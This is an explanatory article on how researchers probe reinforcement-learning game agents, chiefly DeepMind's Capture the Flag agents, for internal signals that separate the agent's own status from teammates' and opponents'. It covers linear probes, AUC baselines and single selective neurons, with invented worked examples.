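# How game-playing reinforcement learning agents represent themselves and other players

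## The games, the agents and what counts as separating self from other

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score for what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. In modern work, the agent is almost always a neural network. When the environment is a game with several players, a good score often depends on facts about particular players, such as which of them is carrying a flag or standing in an opponent's line of sight. Since 2018, researchers have looked inside trained agents for signals that match such facts. Much of their interest is in whether a network's signal for a fact about the player it controls differs from its signal for the same fact about a teammate or an opponent.

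### Training by reward among other players

At each time step the agent receives an observation, and its policy (the rule that the network's weights encode) gives a probability to every available action. The game moves on and returns a reward. Training tries to raise the return, which Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define as the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

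G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. At 15 steps a second, 100 steps is just under seven seconds of play.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained at DeepMind to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams each have a base with a flag. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, carries it home, and scores by touching their own team's flag, which must be safe at base. If an opponent tags the carrier, the flag drops to the ground and the carrier returns to base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players therefore cooperate with their teammates and compete against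 the other team.

"Holds the flag" is a status feature, a yes-or-no fact about one player at one moment. That player is either the agent under study, its teammate or its opponent. This role affects reward as well as tactics. Quake's default points scheme gives a player 6 points for capturing the flag and 5 when a teammate captures it. It gives a player 1 point for picking up the flag but none when a teammate picks it up.

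Other games give every member of a team the same reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps. Each hider receives +1 when all the hiders are hidden and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The hiders all receive the same penalty whichever of them is seen, but the exposed hider should probably move, while a hidden teammate may do better to stay put. The researchers did not reward agents for keeping track of who was who in either this game or the previous one.

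### Partial observability and memory

Both players in a chess game see the whole board, but agents in Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek receive only part of the game's state and have to remember or infer the rest. This condition is called partial observability. A Capture the Flag agent receives a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels, so it often cannot see a teammate in another room. A hide-and-seek agent receives the positions of other players and objects only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its view.

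A network that reacts only to the current observation cannot remember anything, so designers usually give the agent a recurrent network. This network carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next, and computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the latest observation: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ). If an agent saw its teammate pick up the flag ten seconds ago and has not seen the teammate since, any record of that event must be in the hidden state, or in a separate memory store if the design includes one. Most searches for information about other players therefore start with the hidden state.

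In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used the cooking game Overcooked to pair an agent with partners who were fast or slow at preparing ingredients and at serving soup. The agent's observations don't include the partner's speed, so it has to infer this from what the partner does. At the first step of an episode, classifiers that predicted the partner's speed from the agent's hidden state, which acts as its memory, did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on.

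A player's own status is often easier to determine than another player's. In Capture the Flag, the screen displays the player's own team, shield and flag status, so an agent may be able to read a fact about itself when it must remember or infer the same fact about a teammate.

### Self-play and shared weights

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent training with copies or past versions of itself. One of the comparison agents in the Capture the Flag study trained this way, with the same policy controlling all four players in a two-against-two match. The main agents came from a population of 30 different agents, and their teammates and opponents varied from match to match.

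In the simplest form of self-play, one policy plays every side. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this works only if the players have symmetrical roles and egocentric observations, meaning observations that describe the game relative to the player receiving them. Their example is a chess program whose input lists the pieces of the player to move first and the opponent's second. To let the same policy play the other side, the programmer swaps the two lists. The policy's own pieces are therefore always in the first list, so it does not have to learn which pieces are its own.

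In parameter sharing, one set of weights controls several players, each with its own observations and memory. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents worked like this. Agents with separate weights went through the same six stages of strategy but needed more training games. Parameter sharing differs from self-play, which concerns who the other players are during training, and a purely cooperative team with no opponents can also share parameters.

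When players share weights, a "self" signal can track whichever player is supplying the observations rather than a particular character in the game. Suppose teammates A and B run on the same weights, and A picks up the flag. If one unit in the network responds to "I hold the flag", it switches on in A's copy and stays off in B's. B's copy needs some other pattern for "my teammate holds the flag". When B carries the flag, the two copies swap patterns.

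Programmers sometimes break this symmetry on purpose. Agents with shared weights respond identically to identical observations, which can make it harder for them to divide up a task. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to add an identity number to each agent's observation. A network with this input can learn signals for "player 3" instead of signals for "my teammate". The usual format for the number also ties the policy to the group size it trained with, as *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) points out.

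### Linear probes, AUC and the untrained baseline

An agent's hidden state is a few hundred numbers, and a researcher can't tell by looking at them whether they encode that a teammate has the flag. The standard tool for finding out is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the trained agent, runs it through many matches, and stores its hidden state h at each moment with a label from the game engine, 1 if the teammate holds the flag and 0 if not. The researcher then fits one weight per number in h, plus a constant b, so that the score w·h + b is high for moments labelled 1 and low for moments labelled 0, and tests the probe on new matches.

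The probe is deliberately weak because a more flexible classifier might compute the answer itself or memorise its training examples. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes experiments by Hewitt and Liang in which non-linear probes did well even on randomly assigned labels, which can only be learned by memorising them. Linear probes showed a much clearer gap in performance between real and random labels.

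Plain accuracy is a bad way to grade a probe, because most status features are rare. If a teammate holds the flag 5% of the time, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. Many researchers therefore report the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing earns 50% and perfect ranking 100%. Here are five invented moments, with scores from a probe on a trained agent and from a second probe on the same network with random weights:

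| Moment | Teammate holds the flag? | Score, trained network | Score, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | yes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | no | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D | no | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| E | no | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. The trained network ranks the positive above the negative in five of them (all but B against C), so its AUC is 5/6, or 83%. With random weights, the network ranks four of the six correctly, for an AUC of 67%. This untrained baseline shows how much the input and architecture contribute without training. Guessing would score 50%, so in this example half of the trained network's lead over guessing was there before training.

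Real baselines can be higher still. When Alain and Bengio probed a network for recognising handwritten digits, layers that still had their random starting weights reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give the general reason: a wide enough random network mixes its input in so many ways that some weighted sum of the results will match almost any smooth target. In their simulation, a random network of about 100 units allowed a nearly perfect linear readout of the two quantities behind its input, as good as that from a trained network. A high AUC without a baseline is therefore very weak evidence that an agent has learned anything about its teammate. If the baseline is high, the trained network may still contain the information, but the probe can't show that it came from training.

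### Four claims of rising strength

"The network separates self from other" can refer to any of four claims. Each builds on the one before, and evidence for one may not support the next. The claims below use "holds the flag" as the status feature.

1. Probes can decode each player's status. One probe reads "I hold the flag" from the hidden state, another reads "my teammate holds it" and another "an opponent holds it", all of them better than the untrained baseline.
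2. The statuses have different codes. The hidden state depends on who holds the flag, and not only on whether someone does.
3. The codes follow the player's role. The pattern for "my teammate holds the flag" is the same on a new map, in the other team's colour and with a different partner.
4. The agent's actions depend on the difference between the codes.

An agent can easily meet claim 1 and fail claim 2. Suppose that in 100 moments, the agent carries the flag in 10, its teammate carries it in another 10, and neither does in the remaining 80. The hidden state contains a single relevant number, which is 1 when anyone on the team has the flag and 0 otherwise. A probe for "I hold the flag" can use only that number, so it scores the agent's 10 moments and the teammate's 10 moments as 1 and the other 80 as 0. Of the 900 pairs of a positive and a negative moment, the probe ranks 800 correctly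 and ties on 100. Ties count half, so the AUC is 850/900, or 94%. A probe for "my teammate holds the flag" also gets 94%, although nothing in the network distinguishes the two players. The failure shows up only when the researcher excludes the 80 moments in which neither player has the flag. Every remaining pair is a tie, so the AUC drops to 50%. Cross-decoding, which trains a probe on one player's status and tests it on another's, is a more general check for the same problem.

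An agent's codes for itself and another player can differ but still track the wrong thing. If an agent always trains in blue beside the same red-haired partner, its network can develop one pattern for "the red-haired figure has the flag" and another for having the flag itself. A probe will separate the two perfectly, but will fail if the partner's hair colour changes. That agent meets claim 2 but not claim 3. Jaderberg and colleagues made such shortcuts less useful by generating maps at random and assigning agents to the red or blue team at random. The direct test is to train the probe under one set of conditions and apply it under another. Kutluozen and colleagues did this for image networks with two drawing styles that shared the same layout of objects, and they consider transfer between styles a stricter test than accuracy within one style. The test also needs a baseline, because very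 wide random networks in their simulation came close to the trained ones on unfamiliar inputs.

Probes cannot establish the final claim, claim 4. An agent's hidden state might have separate and stable codes for "I hold the flag" and "my teammate holds the flag", even though the agent runs back to base in both cases. A probe could then find the distinction even though it has no effect on that choice. Belinkov cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the network's task, so finding a property with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Behaviour alone cannot establish the claim either, because an agent might run to base in direct response to an icon on its screen, without using anything in memory.

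To connect a code with an action, a researcher has to change the code and watch what the agent does. One way is ablation, which silences a unit or a direction in the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted the agent's future moves from its hidden state far better than baseline probes did from the raw picture of the board. The researchers could then steer the agent by altering the patterns that the probes had found. Sokoban has only one player, so the result has no bearing on self and other, but it is a good example of the evidence needed to support claim 4.

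All four claims rest on labels that the researcher supplies. For their Capture the Flag study, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote roughly 40 questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and took the answers from the game engine. The agent never received the questions or the answers. When they write that the agent has "knowledge" of a feature, they mean that logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, can accurately predict the feature from the agent's internal state. "Self" in this literature means only the player whose actions the network controls, with no claim about whether the network experiences anything.

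## Reading an agent's own status and its teammate's from Capture the Flag networks

The best-known attempt to read facts about several players out of one network is DeepMind's Capture the Flag study, released as a preprint in 2018 and published in *Science* in May 2019. In a tournament with 40 people, a pair of its agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Their skill matters for the probing results because a network that plays badly may contain little worth finding about its teammates.

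### The agent and its memory

Each training match had two teams of two agents. An agent receives an image made up of 21,168 numbers, none of which is a label such as "teammate" or "opponent". Apart from the on-screen display of the player's own status, the network has to distinguish the players by the shapes and colours in view.

Jaderberg and colleagues called their agent FTW ("For The Win"). For each match, they picked one agent at random from a population of 30 and then three others, favouring those of similar skill, so the four players had separate networks. From time to time, an agent that was losing to another copied the stronger agent's weights and settings, and sometimes changed the settings slightly. Teammates could therefore still have closely related networks. The settings included how much reward the agent received for each of 13 kinds of game event, so this process gradually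 tuned the rewards towards winning matches. Training lasted two billion steps, or about 450,000 matches.

Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the agent's knowledge of the game emerged purely from reinforcement learning. But training also included two side tasks, predicting rewards and learning to control changes in the picture. These tasks shaped the hidden state, so some of the information the probes detected may come from them rather than from learning to win.

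The agent's memory has two recurrent parts that run at different speeds. The fast part updates at every step. The slow part updates once every τ steps and stays fixed in between:

h_slow(t) = g(h_slow(t−1), h_fast(t−1)) if t is a multiple of τ, and h_slow(t−1) otherwise

Training adjusted τ from a starting value between 5 and 20 steps, or about 0.3 to 1.3 seconds of play. The slow part predicts how an internal signal that drives the agent's actions will develop over the next τ steps, and training penalises the fast part for straying far from that prediction. This encourages the network to keep information for longer than a single observation. The agent can also write to and read from a separate external memory.

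The probes took both hidden states together, h = (h_slow, h_fast), as input. They did not read the external memory directly, so they would miss a fact that the agent had stored there but not yet read back.

### Two hundred features and how to score them

Jaderberg and colleagues asked each of their 40 questions at five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which makes 200 features. For "Do I have the flag?", one probe must predict from the current hidden state whether the agent has the flag now, and another whether it had the flag 20 frames ago.

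The 20-frame window lasts a third of a second if it counts the game engine's frames, which run at 60 a second, or 1.3 seconds if it counts the 15 a second that the agent receives. A player who carries a flag across the map holds it for longer than that, so the five answers to a flag question usually agree. The 200 features are therefore far from independent, and a good score at the earliest offset is only weak evidence of long memory.

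Logistic regression turns a probe's score into a probability:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researchers used a balanced version, in which the "yes" moments as a group count as much as the "no" moments. If a teammate holds the flag 5% of the time, each "yes" moment gets 19 times the weight of a "no" moment. Without this weighting, the fitting procedure could score quite well by giving every moment a low probability.

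The data covered 4.5 million game situations, as many as one player meets in 1,000 full matches. To test the probes, the researchers used three-fold cross-validation by episode. They divided the matches into three groups, fitted the probe on two and scored it on the third, then rotated the groups. Keeping each match in one group mattered because neighbouring moments are a fifteenth of a second apart and look almost identical. A random split would put near-copies of the training examples into the test, and a probe could score well by memorising them.

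The researchers ran the same probes on FTW agents from several stages of training, on an untrained FTW network, and on an agent trained by self-play with Quake's default points.

### What the agent encoded, and in what order

In their text, Jaderberg and colleagues report AUCs for one feature, "both flags are stray", which means that both flags have been dropped away from their bases. The AUC was 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for the self-play agent. The agent can't easily see whether both flags are stray, since they may be in different rooms, and the researchers use this feature to illustrate how well the agent encoded the past.

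The 21-point gap has no single clear cause, because the two agents differed in their training partners, rewards and memory design. It is also weak evidence of how the agents represent themselves and other players. When both flags are stray, no player is holding either one, and a network can represent that without representing who dropped them.

The results from different stages of training are more relevant, because the input and the architecture alone can't explain a score that rises during training. Features of the agent's own base became readable first, then features of the opponents' base and of picking up the flag. Immediately useful knowledge about the flag became readable before knowledge about tagging or the teammate's situation.

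After 45,000 matches, a tenth of the way through training, the hidden state already encoded the fact that a teammate was holding the flag. The agents reached the level of an average human player later, at around 100,000 matches, according to *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's article about the *Science* version.

At least three explanations fit this order. Agents may learn about themselves before they learn about others. They may also have learned whatever earned the most reward at the time. Early in training, the agent's internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. Later it shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled. Visibility could also explain the order, because an agent starts each match in its own base and returns there whenever an opponent tags it, whereas its teammate is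 often out of sight. A researcher could test the visibility explanation by scoring the probes only at moments when the teammate is on screen. If knowledge about the teammate still came late, visibility would not be the reason.

The agents' behaviour doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. Agents followed their teammates most often midway through training and had mostly stopped by the end, but fully trained agents still had a clear internal signal for a teammate holding the flag.

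### Clusters in the hidden state

Jaderberg and colleagues also mapped the agent's hidden states with t-SNE, which plots each state as a dot on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. t-SNE placed the dots without using labels for the game situation, but when the researchers later coloured the dots by situation, dots of the same colour formed clusters. Each situation combined flag status, the room the agent was in, and whether it was waiting to respawn (return to play after being tagged). The self-play agent's map was less orderly, especially for flag possession.

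The clusters add to the probe scores because a probe can succeed by finding a faint signal that makes up a tiny part of the hidden state, while clusters suggest that the game situation accounts for much of the difference between hidden states. But we should expect some clustering in any network that processes images, because on indoor maps the red base is red and the blue base is blue, and successive moments in one room look alike. Clusters by room are therefore weak evidence of anything learned, and clusters by flag possession are stronger evidence, because the same room can look much the same whoever is carrying the flag.

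A further analysis measured how the hidden state shifts with each feature. For a feature y, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state when y is false from the average when y is true:

r(y) = mean(h | y = 1) − mean(h | y = 0)

If one unit averages 0.8 while the teammate holds the flag and 0.1 the rest of the time, its entry in r is 0.7. These response vectors are easy to compute, but they also reflect whatever tends to accompany the feature. An agent that has the flag is usually running home, so r for "I hold the flag" will also have nonzero entries for units that respond to running home.

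### Matching questions about self, teammate and opponent

A fair comparison between players needs questions that differ only in whose status they concern. Two of the questions that Jaderberg and colleagues quote, "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", don't meet this standard because the first is about the agent's status and the second is about what the agent saw. A good score on the second shows that the network retains some information about recent images, but not whether it tracks what the teammate is doing.

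The same study contains a better set, which the researchers used to classify behaviour. At each step they recorded whether the agent, its teammate or an opponent had captured, dropped, picked up or returned a flag, wording the four events the same way for all three roles.

Even identically worded questions about different players can test different things. A player can carry only the other team's flag, because touching their own dropped flag sends it back to base. "I hold the flag" and "my teammate holds the flag" are therefore about the same flag and can't both be true, whereas "an opponent holds the flag" is about the other flag and can be true at the same time as either. A probe for the opponent question could succeed by detecting that the agent's own team's flag is missing from its base, with no information about any opponent. There are also two opponents, so the answer is yes if either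 of them has the flag. Questions about location or respawning avoid the two-flag problem, and asking about the nearest opponent limits the question to one player.

The fact that self and teammate exclude each other creates a subtler trap. Suppose the hidden state contains only two relevant numbers, A for "someone on my team holds the flag" and B for "I hold the flag":

| Who holds the opponents' flag | A | B | A − B |
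|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Its teammate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can detect "my teammate holds the flag" with an AUC of 100% by giving A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1. The two players produce different patterns in this network, but no part of it represents the teammate. The probe does the subtraction, which the network may never do. This is one reason why the single neuron Jaderberg and colleagues found, which is active only when the teammate holds the flag, is more informative than a probe score, because it shows that the network has computed the answer itself.

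If a probe scores 98% for "I hold the flag" and 90% for "my teammate holds the flag", the network might encode the teammate's status less accurately, or the teammate might just be visible less often. To check, the researcher can split the teammate's flag-carrying moments into those with the teammate on screen and those without, and compare each group with the same "no" moments. Suppose the groups are equal in size and score 97% and 83%, which average to the original 90%. The network then encodes a visible teammate's status almost as well as its own, and nearly all of the gap comes from moments when the teammate is off screen and the network has to remember or infer who holds the flag.

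The 200 probes support the first of the four claims, that each player's status can be decoded. Jaderberg and colleagues fitted each probe separately and did not test a probe for one player on another, so the probes for both players could score highly even if the network used largely the same code for both. They come closer to testing the third claim, that codes follow a player's role, because they scored the probes on matches not used for fitting. But if both sets of matches contain the same mixture of maps and team colours, a probe could combine one cue that works for red players with another that works for blue. A harder test would be to fit the probe only on matches in which the agent played for red and test it on matches in which the agent played for blue. They did not use the probes to test the last claim, about the agent's actions.

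### Probes of later team-game agents

OpenAI Five applied similar methods to Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the system received about 16,000 values at each step, mostly numbers and categories, whereas the Capture the Flag agent received an image. A Dota team can see the map only near its own units and buildings, so teammates are always in view but opponents often are not. If a probe decoded a teammate's status, it might only be recovering a value the game had just supplied. Decoding the status of an opponent that was out of view would be a better test of memory.

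Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, studied how OpenAI Five built up game knowledge during training. They also trained a model on its hidden states to identify plans and subgoals, and found evidence that the agent planned towards subgoals minutes before carrying them out. OpenAI Five chose an action about 7.5 times a second, so two minutes is about 900 decisions. The Capture the Flag probes covered at most the next 1.3 seconds and could have missed information about later events.

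The finding is more about the agent's own future than the status of other players, and it needs its own baseline. Anyone who can see the state of a game can often predict the next few minutes, so a model might forecast a subgoal even if the network contains no plan. One way to deal with this is to compare with the raw board, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban.

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) applied the same kind of comparison to a team game. Its agents control simulated human bodies and must learn to run, get up from the ground and play together. The researchers recorded full games, labelled each state with yes-or-no features much as in the Capture the Flag study, and compared how well those features could be decoded from the agent's raw observations and from its internal representation. Some features were easy to decode from both. The network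 emphasised most features and de-emphasised others. With invented numbers, a feature whose AUC rises from 65% in the observations to 90% in the internal representation is emphasised, and one whose AUC falls from 90% to 70% is de-emphasised.

This comparison catches cases in which a probe only passes on information from the input, but without an untrained baseline, we can't always tell whether the network learned to emphasise that information. The study's examples also show how hard it can be to match facts about the agent with facts about its teammate. The researchers link coordination to awareness of a teammate's position, and getting up from the ground to the agent's understanding of its own pose. Position and pose are different kinds of fact, so a difference between those two scores would be weak evidence that the agent represents itself and its teammate differently.

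More recent work has moved from what another player is doing to what it is about to do. A 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, tests whether agent A's hidden state encodes agent B's intent in a small grid world, where the two agents must reach separate goals through three corridors. If the agents have learned to choose different corridors, A's own plan rules out one of B's options. A probe that reads only A's plan can then guess B's corridor correctly half the time, compared with a third of the time by blind guessing. To remove this advantage, a researcher can score the probe separately for the trials in which A went left, centre and right. A's choice is constant within each group, so the probe has to beat 50% to show that the hidden state contains anything more about B.

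## Finding single neurons that track one player

Jaderberg and colleagues searched their Capture the Flag agents for what they call distinctly selective neurons, such as one that switches on whenever a teammate holds the flag. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the agent's hidden state. Such a neuron shows that the network itself has computed whether a teammate holds the flag, which a high probe score does not show.

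### The one-split test

The researchers recorded 100 matches between the agent and Bot 3, a scripted opponent of medium skill. At 4,500 steps per match, this gave them 450,000 hidden states, each with a yes-or-no label for the feature in question. They then fitted a decision tree of depth 1, a rule that gives one answer if neuron k is above a threshold θ and another if it isn't.

The fitting algorithm compares neurons and thresholds and keeps the pair that best sorts "yes" moments from "no" moments. It judges the sorting by Gini impurity. For a group of moments in which a fraction p have the label "yes", this is

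Gini = 2p(1 − p)

A group with only one kind of label has an impurity of 0, and an even mixture of two labels has an impurity of 0.5. Suppose a teammate holds the flag in 10% of moments. Before any split, the impurity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A neuron that is high in 70% of those moments and never high otherwise splits the data into a pure group and a nearly pure one. This lowers the average impurity to about 0.06, compared with 0 for a perfect neuron.

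Jaderberg and colleagues counted the chosen neuron as distinctly selective if the rule was right in more than 97% of the 450,000 steps.

The neuron was chosen and tested on the same 100 matches. The best of a few hundred candidates will usually look slightly better on the data used to choose it than on new data. There are also far fewer than 450,000 independent cases, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Neither problem is likely to make an unselective neuron look strongly selective, but a second set of matches would provide a fairer test.

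### Which situations had their own neuron

The FTW agent had four highly selective neurons, and the agent trained by self-play with Quake's default points had two. Jaderberg and colleagues describe one FTW neuron as active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. Another responded when an opponent held the flag of the agent's own team. Their 2019 article also shows a neuron for "agent is respawning", a fact about the agent itself.

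The FTW agent therefore had one neuron for its own status and one for its teammate's. The two neurons track different facts, so comparing them directly doesn't show how the network separates self from teammate. That would require knowing how the respawning neuron behaves while the teammate is respawning, or how the flag neuron behaves while the agent carries the flag. The neuron for the team's own flag is even less tied to one player, since either opponent could be the carrier.

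The difference between four neurons and two is suggestive at best. Jaderberg and colleagues coloured their map of hidden states by four basic situations, and there may simply be one neuron for each. The difference, like the gap between the two agents' probe scores, has no single clear cause.

The teammate neuron developed during training. After 45,000 matches, the information that a teammate held the flag was spread over many of the network's units. At around 200,000 matches, a single neuron carried it. The agent had overtaken strong human players shortly before, at around 180,000 matches.

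This change may have been less sudden than it sounds, because a neuron whose accuracy rises only from 96% to 98% would cross the 97% cut-off and be newly counted as selective. In population training, a selective neuron that developed in one agent could also spread to others when they copied its weights, so finding it in ten agents would not show that it developed independently ten times.

Jaderberg and colleagues also checked what the opponent-flag neuron was responding to. They used saliency maps, which show how much a neuron's activation f would change if a given pixel changed slightly:

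saliency at pixel (i, j) = |∂f / ∂xᵢⱼ|, summed over the three colour values

In the situation shown, the neuron was at first most sensitive to the pixels of the opponent carrying the flag, and a moment later it was sensitive to both opponents. Once the carrier had been tagged and the flag was back at base, the sensitivity moved to the on-screen status display. The neuron evidently uses more than one cue, including a display that may reveal the answer. But this is only one situation, and a saliency map covers only the current image, so the map could be almost blank if the neuron were relying on memory of an earlier sighting.

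### What 97% accuracy allows

Plain accuracy is a lenient standard for rare events. The probes on the same agent were scored with AUC, which avoids this problem, but the one-split test used plain accuracy. The table below shows three invented neurons, each tested on 1,000 frames for the feature "my teammate holds the flag". All three pass with the same accuracy.

| Invented neuron | Frames with teammate holding flag | Correct responses | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
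|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often misses | 100 | 71 | 0 | 97.1% | 71% | 100% | 85.5% |
| Responds too often | 100 | 100 | 29 | 97.1% | 100% | 78% | 98.4% |
| Never responds | 29 | 0 | 0 | 97.1% | 0% | undefined | 50% |

Recall is how often the neuron responds when the condition is true. Precision is the share of its responses that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the neuron's accuracy when the condition is true and its accuracy when the condition is false, so a neuron that never responds scores only 50%.

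A neuron with no false alarms reaches 97% accuracy once its recall is 1 − 0.03/p, where p is the fraction of frames in which the status holds. The required recall is 85% when the teammate holds the flag in 20% of frames, 70% at 10%, 40% at 5% and zero at 3%.

Balanced accuracy is low for the silent neuron but barely penalizes the one that responds too often, because 29 false alarms are a small share of 900 "no" frames. That second neuron's precision is below 80%, since more than a fifth of its responses are wrong. Researchers should therefore report recall and precision together, or plot the AUC of the neuron's raw activation, which needs no threshold. Strictly, "if and only if" would require 100% recall and 100% precision.

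How much this matters for the published neurons depends on how often each situation occurred. FTW agents won nearly all their matches against Bot 3 teams, so opponents may have held the agent's flag only briefly, and the opponent-flag neuron could have passed with mediocre recall. However, Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted their selective neurons' activations separately for each situation. A neuron that never responded would produce the same distribution in every situation, so they would be very unlikely to have presented it as selective.

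The base rate also affects comparisons between agents. An agent that wins more flags has a teammate who carries them more often, which makes the test for a teammate neuron harder to pass. A neuron that qualifies in a weak agent could therefore fail the test in a strong one.

### Comparing a neuron's response across players

Even a neuron with excellent recall and precision for "my teammate holds the flag" may not distinguish the teammate from the agent. The one-split test lumps all the "no" moments together, whether the agent has the flag, an opponent has one or nobody does. To test whether a neuron separates players, a researcher should measure its response in each case. Here are the average activations of four invented neurons, on a scale from 0 to 1, in moments when at most one player is carrying a flag:

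| Invented neuron | Agent carries | Teammate carries | Opponent carries | Nobody carries | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | The teammate |
| B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Anyone on the agent's team |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Anyone except the agent |
| D | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 | Any carrier |

All four respond strongly when the teammate has the flag, but only A is specific to the teammate. C distinguishes the agent from other players, but not teammates from opponents.

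Suppose the teammate carries the flag in 100 of 1,000 frames and the agent carries it in 20. If neuron B responds in all 120 of these frames and no others, it scores 98% accuracy, 100% recall, 83% precision and 98.9% balanced accuracy as a detector of "my teammate holds the flag". Only the precision is slightly low. The role table shows that all 20 errors occurred when the agent itself carried the flag, which the precision score doesn't show.

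The published teammate neuron is probably not like B. FTW agents score often, so the agent under study must have carried the flag itself for a fair share of the match. If that share was 13%, a neuron like B would be wrong in 13% of frames and would fail the 97% test. The test is weaker evidence against C and D. If the weak opponents held a flag in only 2% of frames, a neuron that also responded to them could still have passed.

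Averages can mislead in this kind of table, too. A value of 0.45 could mean a steady response at about half strength, or a full response in about half the moments and none in the rest. A researcher can avoid this by calculating the AUC for the teammate column against each of the other columns and reporting the lowest of the three. For neuron B, the AUC would be very high against "nobody carries" but close to 50% against "agent carries".

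The moments in different columns should also match in other respects. Otherwise a neuron that responds to being away from home could seem to track the teammate, because the agent usually runs home when it has the flag itself. Choosing moments from the same rooms, with the agent moving in similar directions, removes much of this problem. Including moments when the teammate is off screen shows whether the neuron responds to the teammate's status or only to seeing a figure with a flag.

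### Single neurons in later agents

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* reports single neurons selective for "agent shooting" and "agent on the ground", both facts about the agent itself. It also compares the network's responses to "agent has fallen" and "teammate has fallen", the closest thing to a matched pair of facts about self and teammate. The units that responded to the agent's own fall formed a localised cluster, whereas the response to the teammate's fall was more distributed.

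The network receives information about its own falls and its teammate's in very different forms, so the difference in how it encodes them doesn't establish that it has a compact code for itself and a diffuse one for others. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* gives each agent measurements of its own joint angles, acceleration and orientation relative to the vertical. For another player's body, it gives only the positions of the hands, feet and pelvis, along with velocity and orientation. The agent can therefore detect its own fall almost directly from one input, but has to combine several to detect a teammate's.

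*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) examined agents that learn a task by following an expert through a simulated world. One "social neuron" clearly encoded whether the expert was present. A "goal neuron" fired when the agent itself entered a goal and kept firing while it stayed there, whether or not it received a reward. The paper identified the goal neuron from how much each unit's activity varied over an episode, without fitting a classifier to labels.

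As in Capture the Flag, one neuron concerns the agent and the other concerns another player, but these neurons encode different facts from the ones in Capture the Flag. We can't attribute the social neuron to reward alone, because training included an extra objective called an attention loss. After comparing three trained agents, the researchers concluded that this loss was at least partly responsible for the agents' awareness of the expert.

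Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, studied agents that search a maze together. They looked at units in a part of the network that predicts the future of both the agent and its partner, and tested them when only the agent moved, only the partner moved, both moved, and both stood still. Some units responded to the agent's own location and hardly at all to the partner's, some did the reverse, and others responded to both.

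Location has many possible values, so the researchers used mutual information instead of accuracy. This measures, in bits, how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about a location:

I(activity; location) = H(location) − H(location | activity)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If a player is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, H(location) is 3 bits. A unit that reveals which half of the maze the player is in narrows the eight rooms to four, so it carries 1 bit. A silent unit carries 0 bits no matter how rare the event is, so this measure avoids the base-rate problem of the one-split test. When Fang and colleagues plotted each unit's information about the agent against its information about the partner, the units fell into separate clusters.

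Other units responded to the distance between the two players, and different units responded most strongly to short, medium or long distances. These units don't fit neatly under "self" or "other", because distance depends on both players.

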